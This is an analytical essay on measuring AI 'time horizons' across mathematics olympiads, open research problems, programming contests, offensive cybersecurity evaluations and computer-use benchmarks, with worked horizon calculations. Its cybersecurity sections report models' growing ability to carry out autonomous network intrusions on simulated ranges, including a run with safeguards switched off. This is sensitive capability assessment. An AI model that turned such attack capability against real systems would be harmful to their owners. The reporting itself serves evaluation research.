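The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours, an average of 90 minutes per problem. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI tested its model under the contestants' rules, with no internet or other tools, and the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

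Solving five of six 90-minute problems would give a horizon of nearly ten hours, assuming METR's usual slope of 0.6. That calculation would treat all six problems as equally hard, but the time allowed was a poor guide to difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI system had solved.

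Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had earned full marks at the 2026 IMO, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the horizon formula has no finite answer for this result.

Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark with expert mathematicians and meant it to be much harder than any contest. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Tier 4 is a separate group of 50 exceptionally difficult problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record on it from 19% to 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

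Those scores come from two versions of the benchmark. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026, so part of the jump from 38% to 98% may come from these changes. Before the revision, 48 Tier 4 problems were used for testing, and OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has had access to 28 of them and their solutions. That access gave its earlier models no visible advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Other models also score far above the old record on the corrected version, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 88%.

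FrontierMath can't be used to estimate Astra's horizon because its human times are too vague and Astra's score is too high. Suppose that every Tier 4 problem takes a specialist 16 hours. Astra's exact score of 97.6% would then imply a horizon of about 1,150 hours (more than half a working year) if the slope is 0.6, or about 140 hours (less than a working month) if it is 1.2. The benchmark provides no evidence for choosing between these estimates.

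Harder contests would not solve this for long. An exam has to be short enough for people to finish in a few hours, and easy to mark. Epoch AI argued in May that text-only benchmarks with those two properties no longer challenge the best models. It proposed giving up at least one of the properties, or setting problems that human experts can't solve either.

### Research problems without a human time

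In 2026, AI systems began solving well-known problems that no mathematician had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several, starting with OpenAI's disproof in May of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, a mathematician announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, found with Claude Fable 5. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240.

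These results go beyond what contests measure. When models won gold at the 2025 IMO, the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years (comment republished in Willison, 2025). Estimating a time horizon requires both a human time for each problem and a success rate. Open problems usually come with neither, so these results don't establish that the mathematics horizon has grown from hours to years.

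Nobody can time a person solving a problem that no person has solved. Success-adjusted time can't be calculated either, because it divides by the share of people who succeed, which so far is zero. The number of years a problem has been open isn't a substitute, since mathematicians may have worked on it for only a few weeks. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, says many of the ones AI solved early on were obscure and that mathematicians had largely forgotten them.

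The remaining option is to guess, as the mathematicians who contributed the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* did. They guessed how long the person best able to solve each problem would need to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of solving it. Their answers ranged from one to four weeks for some problems to three to ten years for others. The contributors generally stressed that these guesses were "quite possibly, no better than noise".

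One of these problems, about constructing large hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points), shows how such guesses would affect a horizon. Its contributor guessed that an expert would need one to three months, according to an earlier version of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it first. Epoch AI then gave several other models four attempts each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once. Taken literally, two successes in four attempts would mean a horizon of one to three months. Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours. At a slope of 0.6, that would give it less than a 10% chance of completing a task that long.

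This is weak evidence. People noticed the problem because a model had solved it, so it is probably easier for AI than most problems guessed to take the same time. Epoch AI later removed it from the set because it decided the problem had never been notable enough to include.

It is also harder to say who counts as a "suitably skilled person" in research. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt says that some mathematicians he considers much better than himself probably couldn't have proved some of his theorems as quickly, because they approach problems differently. A stronger AIME contestant can be expected to need less time on nearly every question. In research, who is fastest depends on the problem, so choosing a different reference mathematician could raise the time estimates for some problems and lower them for others.

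Some problems may be impossible to solve, so no human time could be measured for them. Epoch AI's set asks for objects that a computer program can check, such as a polynomial with certain properties, but some of these objects may not exist or may be too large to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems can't be solved as stated.

Success rates are easier to establish than human times. AI companies announce the problems their systems solve but not the ones they fail on, so a success rate can't be calculated from their announcements. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore tested five models on a list set in advance. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer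 can check every step. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none.

A success rate of 3% is far enough from 100% to be informative, but converting it into a horizon also requires an estimate of how long the tasks would take a human. At a slope of 0.6, a model succeeds 3% of the time on tasks about 57 times as long as its horizon. Astra's horizon would therefore be about 35 hours if each conjecture would take a mathematician one working year of 2,000 hours, and about 350 hours if each would take ten years. Lean complicates the estimate further, because writing a proof in it can take far more work than finding the proof. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

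The time a model spends on a problem is well documented, but it differs from the length of the task. GPT-5.4 Pro took about 80 minutes on another Erdős problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra twice disproved a conjecture Erdős posed in 1931, in 27 hours and in 84 hours.

Without data on how long humans take, a count of solved problems is a less misleading measure of progress than a time horizon. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. But the count mixes different systems, budgets and amounts of human help, and the amount of help can be impossible to determine. After a team of mathematicians used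 AI to solve a long-standing problem about a polynomial with a particular symmetry group, one of them said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. Epoch AI first credited that solution to humans, and in September it added a "human + AI" label for such cases.

A project called First Proof comes closer to providing the data needed to estimate a research horizon. It uses problems that mathematicians have already solved in their own research but have not published. Adamczewski and Bloom write that in the second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. If the contributors also recorded how many hours they had spent on each problem, researchers could fit a curve like METR's. Ten problems would be too few for a precise fit, and adding more would take a lot of work, since thirty expert referees had to read the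 39 proofs submitted in that round.

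## Programming contests

Programming contests set puzzles whose answers are short programs. Each program must typically finish within a strict time limit, and an automatic judge runs it on hidden test cases. The length of a contest is public, but the time contestants need for each problem usually isn't. METR relied on Thomas Kwa's own experience to estimate this time, as it did for mathematics.

### LiveCodeBench

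Old contest problems are all over the internet, often with solutions, so a model may have been trained on them. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that reduces this risk by continually adding new problems. METR used problems from November 2024 to May 2025. Most came from LeetCode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews, and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site.

LiveCodeBench sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard. Kwa gave these median times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes, roughly how long LeetCode problems had taken him when he was preparing for interviews. He assumed that times within a level ranged from half the median to twice the median, so a hard problem would take 20 to 80 minutes. METR warned that these times could be wrong if newer versions of the benchmark contain more problems from Codeforces, a contest site whose problems are much harder.

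METR placed LiveCodeBench among the fields where horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Much of that range of horizons is longer than any problem in the benchmark. The estimated growth rate may also be too high, because the earliest model on the leaderboard, Claude 3 Haiku, may have set the starting point too low. METR thought the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better.

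### Harder, but not just longer

Models' success rates fall more steeply with problem length on LiveCodeBench than on METR's software tasks. LiveCodeBench's easy problems take about 8 minutes and its hard ones about 40, but the hard ones would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones, or more than five hours each, to match METR's slope. If that slope (β, the drop in the log-odds of success each time task length doubles) is 0.6, the log-odds fall by 3.2 over the 5.3 doublings in a factor of 40. On LiveCodeBench they fall by about that much over the 2.3 doublings from 8 minutes to 40, so β is roughly 1.4. A model that solves 95% of the easy problems would then solve about 44% of the hard ones, compared with 83% if β were 0.6.

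METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length. The difficulty is often in finding the right idea, after which the program may be short. Someone who never finds it can work for hours without making progress.

Kwa's times leave out most of this because METR did not adjust them for failed attempts, although it did so for contest mathematics. If people solved every easy problem but only one hard problem in eight, the success-adjusted times would be 8 minutes and 320 minutes, and that factor of 40 would bring the slope down to 0.6. Nobody has measured those success rates, so the steep slope could come partly from leaving out human failures. Adjusting for failures would also make growth look faster, as in contest mathematics, because there would be 5.3 doublings between the easy and hard problems instead of 2.3.

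With Kwa's times unadjusted, assuming a slope (β) of 0.6 exaggerates the horizons of strong models in particular. The table below shows two hypothetical models with a true β of 1.4, each tested on equal numbers of 8-, 20- and 40-minute problems. The last column gives the horizon estimated from the overall score alone, assuming a β of 0.6.

| True horizon | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall score | Estimated horizon |
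|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 86% | 50% | 20% | 52% | 21 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 98% | 90% | 69% | 86% | 172 minutes |

The weaker model's estimate is nearly right, but the stronger model's is almost three times too long. The true improvement is 1.6 doublings, but the estimates make it look like three.

METR avoided this error by using the separate scores for each level, and it found about the same slope for weak and strong models.

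### Results in live contests

Live contests have two advantages over a benchmark. The problems are new, and some of the world's best programmers attempt them under the same time limit as the AI.

| Contest | Time | Problems | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 5 hours, teams of three | 12 | 12 solved (OpenAI), 10 solved (Google) | 11 solved |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | 10 hours | 1 | Second place (OpenAI) | First place |
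| IOI 2025 | Two 5-hour sessions | 6 | Sixth place (OpenAI) | First place |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | Two days | 1 | First place (OpenAI) | Second place |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | 7 hours | 5 | 5 solved (OpenAI) | 3 solved |
| IOI 2026 | Two 5-hour sessions | 6 | 535.4 points (NVIDIA) | 498.27 points |

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for high-school students. Each problem is worth 100 points, and a program that handles only some of the required cases earns partial credit. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. In 2025, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). OpenAI used a group of general models rather than one trained for the contest. A year earlier, its system had narrowly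 missed a bronze medal.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of NVIDIA's system during the 2026 IOI, before the problems were public and without internet access. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12 and 37 points above the best human. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. The system used up to 760 GPUs and could write up to 1,800 candidate programs for each problem. It submitted 50 of them in five rounds, using the scores from earlier rounds to improve later programs.

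That procedure has a large effect on any horizon calculated from the score. On the 2025 problems, a general version of the model earned 304 points without feedback and 502 with the five rounds. If each problem takes a person 100 minutes (a sixth of the ten hours) and the share of points earned is treated as a success rate, the first score gives a horizon of about 100 minutes. The second gives 11 hours at a slope of 0.6, or just under 4 hours at 1.4. These figures are approximate because the contest gives partial credit. Human contestants also see their scores and try again, so the feedback isn't unfair, but in few jobs can a worker have 50 attempts scored.

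By November 2026, the best models no longer needed the feedback. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) gave models 18 problems from three years of the IOI, in a general-purpose coding agent that showed them no scores until they had finished. Google's Gemini 4 Argon ($5.31 per test) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ($6.50) both scored 100%, so the IOI can no longer distinguish between the best models. The 2026 problems came out after the models were trained, so they can't have memorized the answers to those.

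### Contest length and task length

The length of a programming contest is different from the length of the tasks in it. For example, in the five-hour World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university students, each team of three shares one computer, and a problem counts only if the team's program passes every test.

The scoreboard published by ICPC (2025) lists the minute at which each team solved each problem. St. Petersburg State University won by solving 11 of the 12 problems. It solved its first two in minutes 19 and 20, so its members were evidently working on different problems at once. It solved its last in minute 298. Three people working for 298 minutes is 894 person-minutes, or about 81 per problem solved. This figure is a little high because it includes any time spent on the problem they didn't solve.

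TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. A perfect score suggests a minimum for the horizon but gives no finite estimate. If the models had only a 50% chance on each problem, they would solve all 12 once in 4,096 contests. They would need about a 78% chance on each to have at least a 5% chance of a perfect score. If the problems take 81 minutes each, this suggests a horizon of at least 5.8 hours with a slope of 0.6, or 2.5 hours with a slope of 1.4.

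These minimums are rough because the problems vary a lot in difficulty, but they are similar to the 3.6 hours METR measured for GPT-5 on software. However, the human times here come from the best student team in the world, while METR timed ordinary professionals. Most professional programmers would take much longer to solve an ICPC problem, and many would never solve the hardest ones, so measuring against professionals would make the horizon considerably longer.

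There is no 2026 result to compare. ICPC had scheduled that year's finals for November, but its website now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

The 2026 AtCoder algorithm final hints that the problems people find hardest are not always the hardest for AI. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems, A to E, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved them all, and the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). None of the 12 human finalists solved C or E, so the 4,300 points must have come from A, B and D. The system solved C quickly but needed about three hours for D. This is weak evidence, because finalists choose which problems to work on, and some may have skipped C for the extra points on D.

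The result also shows how quickly AI was improving. OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter the algorithm division in 2025. Borys Minaiev, who works on them, said that even six months before the 2026 final they could not have solved most of its problems. He described the winning system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of software that let it use more computing power during the contest.

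### One problem for ten hours

AtCoder's heuristic finals come much closer to being one long task. *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists a single problem and a duration of ten hours. Computing a perfect solution to a heuristic problem is impractical, as in many scheduling and routing problems, so contestants look for the best solution they can find and keep improving their programs until time runs out.

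OpenAI's model led for much of the 2025 contest before Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it. His final score was about 9.5% higher, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model came second, ahead of the other 11 human finalists.

Whether that counts as success on a ten-hour task depends on the pass mark chosen, since heuristic problems don't come with one. The model failed if success means matching the best human after ten hours, but succeeded if it means matching the second-best. Either way, one attempt at one problem is far too little to estimate a 50% success rate.

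The time a person needs to catch up with the AI may be more informative. In 2025, Psyho needed less than ten hours. The 2026 final gave contestants two days, with an overnight break in submissions, to work on one problem that the organizers had chosen to favor people. OpenAI's system won easily. Psyho guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). His guess is the closest these contests come to a human time of several days, but it depends on one problem and one person's judgment. Both finals also tested a kind of work in which a computer can score every attempt.

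### Ratings instead of hours

Competitive programmers already have a scale of ability that needs no timings. Codeforces gives each contestant a rating similar to the Elo ratings used in chess, which go up or down depending on results against other people. On an Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of beating an opponent. Codeforces also rates its problems, so that a contestant with the same rating as a problem has about an even chance of solving it. Treating problems as opponents gives:

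log-odds of success = (ln 10 ÷ 400) × (contestant's rating − problem's rating)

This is the horizon curve with ratings in place of the logarithm of human time. If a problem's rating depended only on its length, each doubling of length would add about 104 points at a slope of 0.6, or 243 at 1.4. A horizon that doubled every four months would then correspond to a steady gain of about 310 or 730 points a year. But LiveCodeBench suggests that length is only part of the difficulty, so this conversion would be unreliable.

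Ratings are probably the better measure within programming contests. They reflect how often people fail, which Kwa's times do not, and nobody has to guess how long a problem takes. But ratings can't be compared across fields. A rating of 3,000 on Codeforces has no equivalent in driving or office work, while an hour of human work means roughly the same thing in each.

Ratings can also reward speed. AtCoder's algorithm final breaks ties in points by how quickly contestants reached their score, adding five minutes for each wrong submission. An AI system that solves the same problems as a person but types faster would rank higher without being able to solve harder problems.

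Ratings also cannot measure how strong a system is if it always wins. OpenAI's system beat every 2026 heuristic finalist, including one who competes as saharan and has a rating of 3318, according to AtCoder (2026). Comparing the system with people can therefore show that it is stronger than they are, but not by how much.

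## Cybersecurity tasks

Other groups have repeated METR's measurement more fully in cybersecurity than in any other field, using their own tasks and experts. Most of the tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles from security competitions. The solver has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, so a program can check the answer. Some puzzles also have a record of how long the first team took to solve them.

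When researchers first tested AI agents on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity puzzles, no agent solved a puzzle that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 11 minutes, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*.

### A first estimate from public puzzles

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), the software engineer Sean Peters combined five datasets totaling 552 tasks. Two consist of short terminal commands, and the other three are puzzles for high-school students, university students and international competitors.

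| Dataset | Tasks | Human time | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1–30 seconds | Estimates, with some tasks timed |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds–4 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds–10 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| NYU CTF Bench | 50 | 2 minutes–6 hours | Estimates made with AI help |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes–25 hours | Time of the first team to solve it |

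Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of about 6 minutes, a tenth of the hour METR had found for software, and that the horizon had doubled about every five months. The human times probably explain part of that gap. The first team to solve a Cybench puzzle is usually among the best in the world, and Peters used those teams' times as reference points when estimating the other human times, which shortens the horizon. The models also got only one attempt at each task and at most 25 actions per puzzle, even on the one that had taken people 25 hours.

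The growth rate has a different weakness. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not operate the tools, so Peters scored them zero on every puzzle. Extrapolating back from 6 minutes, with one doubling every five months, gives GPT-2 (November 2019) a task length of less than a tenth of a second, which is shorter than any task in the five datasets.

### Ten professionals and a longer horizon

Peters reports in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that his project led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit. Lyptus's 2026 study is therefore a second version of his, not an independent check. In a November 2025 plan, Peters proposed running each model three to five times per task, adding tasks based on real software flaws, and paying a professional for time estimates. Lyptus's call for participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered security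 professionals tasks matched to their skills. Ten professionals took part in the study.

Using 291 tasks, Lyptus found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models of early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. Both were above the two trend lines, according to *Import AI 452*. Open models trailed by 5.7 months, which is one doubling at the rate since 2024, so their horizons were about half as long.

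An increase from 6 minutes to three hours in eight months would take five doublings, but Lyptus's growth rate would produce fewer than one and a half. At that rate, the best models of June 2025 would already have had a horizon of about 70 minutes. Most of the apparent jump must therefore come from the new tasks, times and test conditions.

The same changes explain why the long-run doubling time is so much longer than Peters's. Lyptus put GPT-2 at about 30 seconds, hundreds of times higher than his trend line does, but raised the estimate for mid-2025 only about tenfold. Raising the early estimates more than the recent ones flattens the trend, which lengthens the doubling time. The estimated doubling time since 2024 avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how one scores a model that can't use a computer.

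### The AI Security Institute's estimates

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of self-contained security tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% time horizons for these tasks. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, as in METR's software results, the model's 50% horizon would be about 80 minutes. This is close to what Lyptus's trend implies for the period and far above Peters's 6 minutes.

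In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Such a large revision in three months is a reason for caution, because these trends are based on few models. However, leaving out any one model moved the new estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. The jump doesn't seem to be limited to AISI's tasks, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a seven-month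 lead would mean a horizon nearly three times as long as expected.

### How the token budget changes the result

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and a token budget limits how many an AI agent can use on a task. The horizon depends heavily on it:

| Model | Success rate | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million |
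| One recent model (AISI) | 80% | about 40 minutes at 2.5 million | about 4 hours at 50 million |
| Best models of mid-2026 (AISI) | 80% | about 2 hours at 2.5 million | about 14 hours at 50 million |

In all three rows, each doubling of the budget makes the horizon 1.5 to 1.7 times as long.

The AISI figures come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which also explains much of the effect. For each of 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed. That number rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a human, or a little more slowly. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and a failure on those tasks may only mean that the agent had to stop early. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and none completed it with a budget under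 30 million tokens.

The token budget is only one of the limits on task length. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows as the time it takes a human, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. If models failed only because they ran out of tokens, a budget 20 times larger would let them complete tasks at least 20 times longer, but the horizon of the best models grew only sevenfold.

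Lyptus's larger figure should also be discounted somewhat. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus used the 10-million-token budget only on tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had already failed. If those runs started afresh, the model got a second try as well as a larger budget. Suppose that, among tasks as long as its horizon, the model always solves a third, never solves a third and solves the rest half the time, much like GPT-5 on METR's tasks. A second try at the same budget would then raise its success rate from 50% to 58%. At a slope of 0.6, that alone would make the horizon about 1.5 times as long, compared with the 3.4-fold increase Lyptus found. The larger budget therefore probably accounts for most, but not all, of the increase.

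AISI caps its main series at 2.5 million tokens, although it knows that this understates what models can do. Using the same cap for every model makes results from different years comparable. The best models also succeed so often without the cap that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

The token cap also affects the growth rate, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released in the year before its July 2026 analysis, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of five months at the smaller budget would be about three months at the larger one. The smaller budget is closer to what a model can do at low cost, and the larger one to what it can do for someone willing to spend more, so neither gives the "true" rate.

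### Running out of long tasks

Even with the cap, AISI's tasks became too easy. As of May 2026, the longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

Because these models' success rate never fell to 80%, even on the longest tasks, their results give only a rough minimum for the 80% horizon. AISI also had only a few timed human attempts at those six tasks, so an error in one or two of the times could noticeably change the estimate. The 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens is also uncertain because it is longer than any task in the set in May.

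Harder tasks exist, but they don't automatically provide a horizon. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results on FrontierCyber, the security company's test on real software and hardware:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The models still have plenty of room to improve, but Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. The method's logistic curve assumes that success falls steadily as tasks get longer, so it would fit neither model's results well even if the difficulty levels corresponded to how long the challenges take people.

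### Simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into. Attacking a range is more like a single long task than solving a puzzle is. Mythos Preview completed the 20-hour attack mentioned above, on a range called The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. On a second range, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had only these two ranges at the time and did not use them to estimate horizons.

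For example, on the first range alone, a 20-hour task, six successes in ten attempts would give Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 32 hours at a slope of 0.6, and three in ten would give GPT-5.5 a horizon of 7.5 hours. This fourfold difference comes from three extra successes, which could easily be luck.

The latest results are more lopsided. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, covers AISI's hardest range so far, a better-protected network with no planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

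| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap in AISI's main series. The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most companies' networks, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

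The model ran for 15.4 hours and AISI took five months to build the range, but neither figure is the time a human would need to complete the task. Even a good estimate of that time would not be enough to calculate a time horizon, because all the runs are on one task. A horizon depends on the share of equally long tasks a model can complete, and twelve successes in a row show only that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network.

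### How separate cybersecurity is from software

For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time for METR's 80% horizons over the same period, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024. Software horizons doubled every 4.2 months and cybersecurity horizons every 4.7. AISI chose its own tasks and experts, so the similarity is good evidence that METR's fast recent growth isn't due only to METR's choice of tasks.

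The match between the cybersecurity and software doubling times is less exact than it looks. AISI's November 2025 estimate of an 8-month doubling time would have made progress in cybersecurity look about half as fast as in software. If the trend since late 2024 were also 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and progress would be faster in cybersecurity than in software.

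The absolute horizons are harder to compare. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.2 hours on Lyptus's tasks and about 12 hours on METR's, though Cotra gave the METR figure a very wide confidence interval. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed more tokens, so the token budget could account for much of that gap. Measurement differences may also explain most of the tenfold gap that Peters found in 2025.

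Cybersecurity is also closely related to software engineering. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code, and exploiting it usually requires writing some. METR's task set includes security problems. The 162 NL2Bash tasks in Peters's study involve ordinary terminal commands and have little to do with security. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees the models' growing cybersecurity ability mainly as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, software and cybersecurity horizons should grow at similar rates, and the AISI results are closer to a replication of METR's software trend than to evidence from a distant field.

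## Using computers and browsers

The agents in most cybersecurity tests type commands into a terminal and read the text that comes back. Ordinary office work happens in windows, menus and forms that people operate by sight. For an agent to use these, the software that runs it takes a screenshot and passes it to the model. The model works out what is on the screen and chooses an action, such as clicking on a point, typing a sentence or scrolling down. The software carries out the action, waits a few seconds and takes another screenshot. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds, and the model doesn't see what happens between screenshots.

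OSWorld tests computer use on a real desktop with ordinary programs, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong research group behind the benchmark, lists 369 tasks on its *OSWorld* website, though testers may leave out eight that depend on Google Drive. Each task is graded pass or fail, and the median human time is about two minutes.

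WebArena tests agents on working versions of everyday websites. Its agents can read a page's DOM, the structured text a browser uses to draw the page, so they don't have to work out a button's coordinates from a screenshot.

### Two years behind

METR included OSWorld and WebArena in its July 2025 comparison. It took the human times for OSWorld from the lengths of demonstrations, and those for WebArena from records the benchmark's developers published. People had succeeded on only 72% of the OSWorld tasks, so METR divided each OSWorld time by 0.72, which raises a time of 2 minutes to about 2.8 minutes.

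The horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, mathematics and science questions, but they were growing at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use lagged by about two years. This is consistent with the size of the gap, since a fiftyfold difference is 5.6 doublings, which would take 23 months at four months per doubling.

These estimates were among METR's least certain, because it had only overall scores and no other field with such short horizons for comparison. It therefore couldn't tell whether a field that started far behind would catch up, keep pace or stagnate.

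### Was it the clicking?

METR first hypothesized that the agents had poor tools. OSWorld's developers had found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures they examined. An agent that clicks the right spot 95% of the time and never recovers from a miss would finish a 14-click task only about half the time, however well it understood the task. If inaccurate clicks were the whole problem, fixing them would close most of the gap at once.

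However, agents did about as poorly on WebArena as on OSWorld, even though they could read WebArena's pages as text. METR therefore doubted that inaccurate clicking explained the results there. The agents may have failed the two benchmarks for different reasons, so inaccurate clicking could still have been the main problem on OSWorld. But the comparison suggests that agents would have had short time horizons in 2025 even if they had always clicked accurately.

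### Two-minute tasks become easy

Agents then improved quickly on short tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, the version of the benchmark introduced in July 2025, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% by mid-2026. A June comparison by R&D World (2026) lists higher scores for Claude Mythos Preview (85.4%) and Claude Fable 5 (85.0%). By August the best agent had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). All of these scores are well above the 72% that people achieved on the original tasks.

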